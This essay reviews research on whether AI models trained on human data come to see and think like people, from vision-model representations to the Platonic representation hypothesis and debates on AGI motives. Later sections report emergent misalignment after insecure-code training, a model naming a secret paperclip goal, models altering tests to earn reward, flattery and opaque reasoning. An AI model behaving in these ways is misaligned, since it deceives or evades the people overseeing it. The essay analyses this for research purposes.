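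The adjustment only recombined existing features, so the networks must have contained more information about how people judge similarity than their original distances reflected. Similarly, the chess program Maia-2 encoded threats that did not affect its moves when it played as a beginner. The networks represented food and animals well, but did much worse with sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. Royal objects may be hard because they share a social role more than an appearance. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) extended this approach by training human similarity judgements into the models themselves.

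Linsley and colleagues describe another method, harmonization. While a network learns to label pictures, the training also penalises it for relying on different parts of the picture from those that people highlighted. A network that correctly answers "bird" is still penalised if its answer depends on the branch. Networks trained this way made more human-like decisions and predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons significantly better, even without training on neural recordings. This is good evidence that very accurate networks need not become less like primates. It also suggests that the networks had lacked information about how people see, which more captioned photographs would not necessarily provide.

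*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur in 2025, the most ambitious attempt to model human decisions. Its developers took a language model already trained on a broad range of text and trained it further on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They object that most models of the mind cover only one kind of behaviour. Prospect theory, for example, is an influential account of how people make choices, but it doesn't explain how they learn, plan or explore. Centaur is meant to cover many kinds of experiment with a single model.

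Centaur's developers, like Maia's, trained it to predict what people do, not to find the best answer. Maia needed only chess games, but Centaur started with broad human text, which makes it an unusually direct attempt to combine generality with human-likeness. To find out how much each kind of data contributes, researchers could train the same network from random weights on the same experiments, then compare both versions on a kind of experiment neither was trained on.

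Accurate predictions of people's choices would not show that Centaur chooses the way people do. Many psychology experiments repeat similar choices dozens of times, and people often stay with an option that has just been rewarded. A model could learn this habit and predict many choices correctly while ignoring the instructions. Researchers could test for this by rewriting the instructions so that people would choose differently. A model that had learned only the habit would make the same predictions as before. A model might also predict ordinary participants well but succeed at tasks no person could do, such as repeating a list of hundreds of digits after seeing it once. Its training data would not rule this out unless some of the experiments tested the limits of memory.

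### The convergence hypothesis

Models may also become alike without anyone training them to. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks with different architectures, objectives and data are converging on the same way of representing the world. They drew on many earlier examples and added a comparison of vision and language models. As these models get larger, the two kinds increasingly represent the same things as similar and the same things as different. For example, both might represent a beach and a harbour as similar, the vision model from photographs and the language model from descriptions.

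Huh and colleagues think this happens because all the models are learning about one reality. They compare their idea to Plato's, in which the things people see are imperfect versions of ideal forms. In their mathematical version, explained in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a network learns how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / [*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)] )

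Suppose cups appear in 1% of scenes and saucers in 2%. If they were unrelated, both would appear in 0.02% of scenes. If they actually appear together in 0.4%, that is 20 times as often, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 20, or about 3.0. A vision model could learn this from photographs and a language model from descriptions. If each model represents "cup" and "saucer" as lists of numbers whose dot product matches the PMI, and does the same for every other pair, the two models will agree about which things tend to appear together.

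If the hypothesis is true, a system could come to represent the world much as people do just by learning enough about the same world, even without human data. AlphaZero's discovery of human chess concepts fits this, as does the finding that training DINOv3 on satellite images made it somewhat more brain-like.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide more direct evidence. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or separate patterns of variation, in vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Some dimensions appeared in nearly all the networks, while others appeared in only one. The shared dimensions best matched human brain scans. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

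So few dimensions may be enough partly because of how researchers measure similarity. According to *Representation Biases*, networks can represent some features much more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. Simple features often dominate, even when the network also uses complicated ones. A comparison with the brain may therefore pick up mainly the simple features. A network and a brain could seem alike because both respond strongly to edges and colours, even if they recognise tools or faces differently. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* describes it as an open question whether the features that networks share are mostly visual ones like these or concern categories of object.

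The evidence that models are converging also depends on how similarity is measured. A common method finds each item's nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many the two lists share. If three of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in another, the overlap is 30%. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that different models learn surprisingly similar representations, but points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to others appears only with this nearest-neighbour measure. If other measures don't show the same trend, better models may match on which items are closest without matching on the larger arrangement, such as whether animals are closer to plants or to vehicles.

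Some of the agreement may also be accidental. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative to the Platonic view. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), its objection is that larger models offer more room for random correlations, so a measured increase in similarity may not come entirely from learning about the same reality. A fair test would have to subtract the similarity that unrelated networks of the same size would show by chance.

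*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds an objection from philosophy called the disjunction problem. Suppose a network shows the same pattern of activity whenever it sees a cat and when it sees a small dog in poor light. The pattern could represent cats, in which case the network is sometimes mistaken, or it could represent "cat or small dog in poor light", in which case the network is always right. Correlations can't show which it represents, because the pattern occurs on the same occasions either way. Two networks could therefore have matching patterns that mean different things. The paper suggests improving the hypothesis by considering how networks use their representations in tasks.

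*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations learned from different kinds of data are alike, but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so a network's representation can't converge on them. That seems right about the wording, but networks might still all learn the same relationships between things, such as the link between cups and saucers, because those relationships exist in the world.

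*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons from the hypothesis that if models and brains are approaching the same ideal representation, changes that bring models closer to it should also make them more like the brain. In vision, this is true only up to a point. Training, larger size and the use of ordinary photographs as training data all made DINOv3 more brain-like, but in larger comparisons the similarity levelled off or fell as models continued to improve. The most accurate networks don't seem to be converging with people, though they might still be converging with one another.

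Even where models do converge, the cause may be people's choices about what to record as much as the world itself. People decide what to photograph and write about, and they pay far more attention to faces and food than to gravel. Images and text from the web both reflect these preferences, so the training data of a vision model and a language model are less independent than they look. Better tests would use data that people had not selected because it interested them. The satellite version of DINOv3 comes closest, since it was trained on a random sample of images of the ground from above. It became partly brain-like, and Raugel and colleagues think that simple visual patterns common to most environments are enough to produce the features of early visual areas. The model trained on people's photographs was still closer to the human brain in most of the regions they examined.

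## Whether a system trained on human culture will have a human-like mind

Of the five ways in which a system can resemble a person, similar motives are the hardest to test for. An unusually explicit argument that AI systems will have minds like ours comes from Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience while running a start-up. Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could learn as wide a range of things as a person can. The argument has four premises:

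1. A general learner's objective, architecture and training data determine what kind of mind it develops.
2. All highly intelligent systems need largely the same main objectives.
3. Architecture constrains the mind only weakly, and successful architectures tend to be alike anyway.
4. The training data will be human, because AGI will learn human languages and grow up in human culture.

If capable machines and capable people have similar objectives and are built in similar ways, any differences between their minds would come mainly from the data they learn from. Cannell therefore expects AGI to be familiar rather than alien, and even to share most of our cognitive biases. He thinks data matters greatly for people too. He suggests that a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best become a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer.

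A human-like mind is not necessarily kind. Cannell points out that stories are full of human villains, and he thinks a powerful design could be completely unsafe if its developers simply trained it on the internet. He wants developers to test designs first in simulated worlds whose inhabitants have no concept of a computer.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but the other three can be challenged, and so can the inference from human data to a human mind.

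### Shared objectives

Cannell's main candidate for a shared objective is empowerment, which roughly means having many options later on. An agent's empowerment is the most information that its choice of actions could carry about what it observes afterwards. If every action has a definite result, this is

empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes the agent can bring about)

A traveller who can reach eight towns by nightfall has 3 bits of empowerment, and one who can reach only two has 1 bit. Money, health, knowledge and allies usually increase empowerment, and they help with almost any long-term goal, from writing a novel to winning an election. Cannell also argues that a learner needs a drive like this because the real world rarely provides clear rewards. A baby, for example, must learn a lot before it can achieve anything that matters to evolution.

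Steven Byrnes agrees with much of this, but in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* he distinguishes a learning algorithm from the trained model it produces. He thinks successful learning algorithms may well resemble the brain's. But if developers trained the same brain-like algorithm with 1,000 different reward functions, they could get 1,000 wildly different sets of desires. For example, they could reward a system for making paperclips, which is unlike anything evolution rewarded. The resulting systems might behave alike for a while, since a system that wants paperclips and one that wants to cure malaria both have a use for money, but they would spend it differently.

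Cannell's own account of people supports this objection. He says that an agent driven only by empowerment would accumulate food, wealth and power but rarely use them to raise children, so evolution had to add other drives, such as lust, fear, anger and love. If so, empowerment, the objective that all intelligent systems share, explains human ambition but not much of what distinguishes people from other ambitious creatures.

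Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how much of human motivation evolution had to build in. Cannell thinks children learn to seek status because influencing their parents gives them more control over their surroundings. Byrnes thinks this desire is innate, as is the desire for revenge, which people often pursue even when it ruins their other plans. But when Byrnes guessed it would take thousands of lines of code to fully describe a person's reward function, Cannell said this sounded reasonable. If that guess is correct, a developer who wanted an AI to have human motives would have to get many details right.

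Byrnes adds that people, including sociopaths, vary greatly in the strength of their social drives, and that people anywhere in this range can be highly competent. This suggests that intelligence doesn't require one particular set of social motives. Sociopaths also grow up in human culture like everyone else, which is some evidence against relying on culture to supply those motives.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, considers the objective the most important difference between animals and language models. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, responded to an interview in which Richard Sutton discussed language models. lnebres, in *speaking with ghosts*, quotes the central passage, which calls the models "ghosts", or imperfect replicas of humanity distilled from its documents. As Karpathy put it in an interview quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, developers train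 models by imitating people and not by evolution. Karpathy's *The space of minds* compares the pressures on each:

| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Main pressures** | Surviving and reproducing in a dangerous physical and social world | Predicting human text, then earning reward on tasks and approval from users |
| **Likely tendencies** | Fear, anger, curiosity, and a desire for power and status | Imitating text, guessing what a task rewards, and flattery |
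| **Cost of failing at one kind of task** | Possibly death | Usually small |

These comparisons are informal, but they show a gap in Cannell's argument. Even if every capable system needs some empowerment, its developers also train it for purposes different from the ones that shaped people.

### Similar architectures

Cannell's best evidence that architecture constrains minds only weakly is human echolocation. When visual input is missing, parts of the brain that normally process vision can process echoes instead, which people use to find their way. He argues that the architecture made vision likely, but different data produced a different result.

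Byrnes gives some reasons to expect learning algorithms to converge. People have invented a few important algorithms more than once, and AI researchers have arguably reinvented methods the brain already uses, such as learning by predicting sensory input. He admits that artificial neural networks are poor evidence of independent convergence, because their designers took the idea from neuroscience. He also questions Cannell's claim that the brain's efficiency means AGI must resemble it, since a very different algorithm might reach the same efficiency limit.

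Earlier comparisons of language models partly support Cannell, since changing the architecture usually made less difference than changing the data. But architecture mattered more on unfamiliar text. An AGI would face many situations that no one had written about, so its architecture could matter most in the cases that are hardest to check in advance. Vision models also give reason for caution, because the most accurate ones stopped becoming more like the brain.

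Transformers may not be the kind of system Cannell had in mind. He thought that in their 2022 form they were unlikely to lead to AGI, partly because they lacked the brain's repeated internal processing. If a transformer-based system becomes fully general, that will weaken his claim that intelligence has one natural design.

### What it takes to learn from human culture

Placing a machine among people isn't enough to give it human training data. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary robot that wanders around a loving family's house until it finds a chessboard, then spends ten years playing chess against itself. It has the same home as a human child but learns only chess. An environment becomes training data only when something in the learner turns events into errors to reduce or rewards to seek. Evolution supplied much of that mechanism in children, while developers choose it for machines.

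What a machine is trained to do can matter even when it learns from the people around it. Suppose a program watches a family through a camera and learns to predict what will happen next. It will learn to say "I'm hungry" when a person would probably say it. If its designers also give it an internal signal for hunger, it will learn to ignore the signal, because its own hunger doesn't help it predict other people. A child in the same family says "I'm hungry" because of their own hunger.

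Language models learn from text in a similar way to this program. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes says that a language model can turn a prediction into an action by writing the word it predicts. People can't do this, because predicting what a friend will say involves sounds, while speaking requires commands to the muscles of the throat. People do copy one another, but they do it because they have a reason to, such as wanting to fit in.

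This weakens the argument that training on human data gives a model human motives, but it may strengthen the argument that the model will behave in human-like ways. Pretraining directly rewards a model for reproducing what people write, whereas a child can reject much of the culture they grow up in.

### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a model that perfectly reproduced what people say would not be human-like inside. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a language model to an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. Like the model, she must learn what each particular person will say next, rather than how to play an average drunk.

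Nobody would expect a woman to become drunk by learning to predict what drunk people will say. Suppose someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, much as training adjusts a network's weights. An adjustment that made her drunk would also make her careless, and she might confuse what one person would say with what another would say. Her predictions would get worse, so the process would not make such adjustments. By the same reasoning, a model trained on descriptions of psychedelic experiences should not end up thinking like a person on drugs.

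People sometimes predict anger by imagining that they are angry themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because people have similar brains and can use their own as a model of someone else's. A network starts with nothing like a human brain, so it lacks this shortcut, and they see no reason to expect that it would learn to predict anger by becoming angry.

The analogy works well for traits that make prediction harder. The chess program Maia-2, for example, can imitate a beginner's mistakes without having a beginner's ignorance.

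But drunkenness is a convenient example, because being drunk would harm the actress's work. Other traits may be necessary for it, since predicting what a skilled person will write sometimes requires some of that person's skill. A model can reliably predict the answer to 347 × 28 only if it has some method of multiplication. Similarly, an actress who had to predict every line of a new proof would have to do more than sound like a mathematician.

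A model trained on human culture might acquire human motives, or it might only learn to predict their effects. To predict what a kind person will do, the model needs to know what would help others. It may not need to care about helping them, but caring wouldn't necessarily interfere with prediction the way drunkenness would. The bar example doesn't show which is more likely.

The actress also has a life outside the job. She was sober when she arrived, she has her own reasons for doing the work, and she will go home afterwards. A network starts with random weights and has no earlier personality to return to. Anything resembling a motive must come from its training and whatever its architecture makes easy to learn. The analogy therefore assumes that someone separate exists behind the performance, which is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares need to show. They describe what lies behind a language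 model's "mask" as both unknown and not very human-like, but the less we know about it, the harder it is to be confident that it isn't human-like. (Their book gives separate arguments that training produces strange preferences.)

Their argument about the burden of proof is stronger. An actress playing an angry character may draw on real anger, since we know she has felt it at some time, but we don't know that a model has. If developers train a system to write what an angry or kind person would write, its sentences are weak evidence that it is angry or kind.

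### Training on bad code

Experiments with language models can test whether traits that go together in people also go together in a model. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, and some expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because the training examples covered only a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In a related case, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

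Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They suggest that when training rewards a response, the model becomes more like the sort of character who would have given that response. This resembles Bayes' rule:

P(character | response) ∝ P(response | character) · P(character)

Suppose a model starts out expecting a competent, honest programmer. These invented figures show how its expectations would change if it saw insecure code that nobody had asked for:

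| Character | At the start | Chance of writing the code | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competent and honest** | 90% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| **Careless** | 9% | 20% | 50% | 31% |
| **Malicious** | 1% | 90% | 25% | 69% |

After two examples, malice is the most likely explanation, and a malicious character would also give harmful answers about other subjects. Real training adjusts weights rather than calculating such a table, but it may have a similar effect.

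A further experiment supports this explanation. Researchers changed the training examples so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. The code itself stayed essentially the same, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. An honest programmer and a malicious one might both fulfill such a request, so the code is weak evidence of which one wrote it. Marks and colleagues compare the original and modified training to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

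Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after training had caused emergent misalignment. The pattern also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Artificially strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The misaligned behaviour therefore seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned from human writing.

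These results are good evidence that human data affect how a model's behaviour generalises. People who do one bad thing are more likely to do others, at least in human writing, and the model has learned this connection. This is roughly what we would expect from Cannell's argument.

They are much weaker evidence about motives. A model can write that it wants to take over the world because a villain would write that, without being disposed to act on it. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see whether the model pursued the same goal over long periods, in situations unlike any story, and when doing so reduced its reward. Even then, the goal might not be a human one, since planning to conquer the world is more typical of fictional machines than of careless programmers.

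### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots in general. In pretraining, a model learns to continue stories, speeches and arguments, so it has to keep track of what different people believe and want. In one of their examples, a model that had only been pretrained continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model wrote that David secretly wanted the job himself and gave her a lukewarm reference. Later training uses this ability to create one main character, the Assistant, whose lines the user reads.

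According to Anthropic's short summary *The persona selection model*, a chatbot seems human because its developers built the Assistant out of characters in human text. The summary mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person and said it would wear a blazer and tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. It is hard to see why a developer would reward such claims, but a human character might easily make them.

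Comparisons of models before and after this later training also support the account. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that distinguished the Assistant from other characters. The direction existed before the later training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's usual position along this direction, and its behaviour became less like the Assistant's.

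Some behaviour fits this account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model worked out that it did, answered that it didn't, then apologised and changed its answer. Few people would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a sensible character but lacked the ability to do it consistently, as a bad novelist might. That is plausible, but it makes the account difficult to refute, because researchers can attribute human-like behaviour to the character and strange behaviour to a lack of skill. The account would be easier to test if researchers stated in advance which mistakes should disappear as models improve.

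Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the model has goals apart from those of the Assistant, the character it plays. The model may be like an actress with purposes of her own, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. People who hold this view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. If they are right, even a complete understanding of the Assistant would not be enough to predict what the system will do. Alternatively, the model may be more like a computer running a simulation in which only the character has goals. A human-like Assistant would then have the only motives that matter.

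### What people write about AI

A model trained on human culture learns about fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator as well as about people. Early in post-training, it also learns that the Assistant is an AI. Human text could therefore lead it to act the way people imagine machines act rather than the way people act.

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning, which mentioned being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued that its goal was to make paperclips. This goal is a famous example from discussions of dangerous AI, and the researchers consider it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training would have encouraged the model to name it. But they had practically asked for a secret goal, so the answer shows what the model thinks a secretive AI would want, not what Claude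 would do without the prompt.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such text more directly by changing the pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved worse when a larger share of the data described AI behaving badly, and better when a larger share described AI behaving well. The effect remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. This is valuable evidence because it comes from changing the pretraining data itself, instead of comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

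Developers seem to have some choice about which part of human culture a model reflects, and they may also need to add to that culture. Marks and colleagues want an assistant to be comfortable with being switched off and to work well with many copies of itself, but few characters in books face either situation. For this reason, Anthropic has trained models on newly written stories and descriptions of AI. The more of an assistant's character comes from such material, the less its training data support the prediction that it will have an ordinary human mind.

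Here too, the evidence is about behaviour. A story about an AI that helps people for years fits both an AI that cares about them and one that is waiting for an opportunity to betray them. A model could learn either lesson and still do well in most tests. Longer stories in which the AI has clear opportunities to betray people and never does would favour the first lesson but couldn't rule out the second. Yudkowsky and Soares went further, writing that a model trained only on humanity's kind words might produce beautiful sentiments, but these would still be a performance.

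### Reinforcement learning and the human imprint

The evidence from characters and stories mostly concerns what models learn from human text, but developers increasingly train models by reward. Karpathy has attributed progress in 2025 mainly to longer reinforcement learning runs on models of about the same size, using computation that developers had originally intended for pretraining. Reward doesn't directly favour a human way of doing a task, so if a strange method passes the tests more often, training will make it more common.

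Byrnes expects very capable systems to lose most of their human-like traits. He argues that an AI has only two practical ways to do something extremely difficult, which are to imitate people who know how to do it or to search for actions that achieve a given result. Imitation tends to produce systems that aren't ruthless, because most people aren't ruthless. Searching for results tends to produce ruthless ones, because nothing in the search rules out a harmful method unless the objective penalises it. Even then, a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught.

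He therefore disagrees with Cannell less about present language models than about what will replace them. Byrnes thinks that today's models owe nearly all their ability to pretraining, and he cites several papers from 2025 that play down the contribution of reinforcement learning. One reader replied that developers have been using more of it, so those papers may not describe later models. If reinforcement learning mainly helps a model better use what it learned from text, the model's motives, if it has any, may still depend largely on that text. But the characters in the text are a less reliable guide to those motives if reinforcement learning now supplies much of the ability.

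Byrnes also argues that imitation can't take a system far enough. People invented language, science and industry without any outside source of training data. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years and checking whether they have made comparable progress. To keep learning, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks errors would accumulate unless the models tested whether their ideas achieve results, and that over the centuries this testing would dilute the influence of pretraining until almost none remained.

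Byrnes thinks current models can't fully imitate how people learn. A model might imitate Joe before he studies a branch of mathematics and Joe after a month of study, but not the learning in between. Models have since produced original research mathematics, so they can go beyond their training texts to some extent. But Byrnes sets a far higher standard, which is whether they could build whole new fields of knowledge on top of one another without human help. One new proof doesn't show that they could.

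The reader's best reply was that people in that sealed world would also pursue results, yet most of them wouldn't become ruthless, because their social instincts affect what they pursue. Perhaps a model that began by imitating people could continue to judge results by something like human values. One weakness in the comparison is that human genes restore the same social instincts in every generation, whatever the previous generation has learned, whereas nothing automatically restores a model's pretraining after reinforcement learning has changed its weights. Developers would have to do this deliberately, for example by returning to human text during training or penalising large departures from the original model.

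In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, from June 2026, Byrnes still held that there are strong reasons to expect superintelligence to be ruthless unless researchers make a technical breakthrough. His prediction is about systems that learn in ways current ones mostly don't, so the friendliness of today's assistants can't refute it. The prediction also gives little reason to think that today's assistants are secretly ruthless.

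Reinforcement learning might also change which human traits a model shows without making it less human-like. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program but gets the reward by altering the tests. If Marks and colleagues are right, this is much like training it on insecure code. The model would become more like a character who cheats, and it might take on other traits that cheats have in human writing. Rewarding it for users' approval could similarly make it more like a flatterer. Both changes would be undesirable but recognisably human. Karpathy thinks further training could gradually make his "ghosts" more like animals.

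Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by saving copies of a model throughout a long run of reinforcement learning and checking whether the patterns that represent dishonest people in ordinary text also become active when the model cheats. If they do so throughout the run, reward is probably selecting among characters the model learned from people. If the model cheats more often while those patterns stay inactive, it has probably learned a way of cheating that depends little on human examples. The model's written reasoning could also help distinguish them, because heavy training by reward might turn it into a shorthand that people can't follow. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account rules this out, since the model may treat its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or as working notes for producing an answer.
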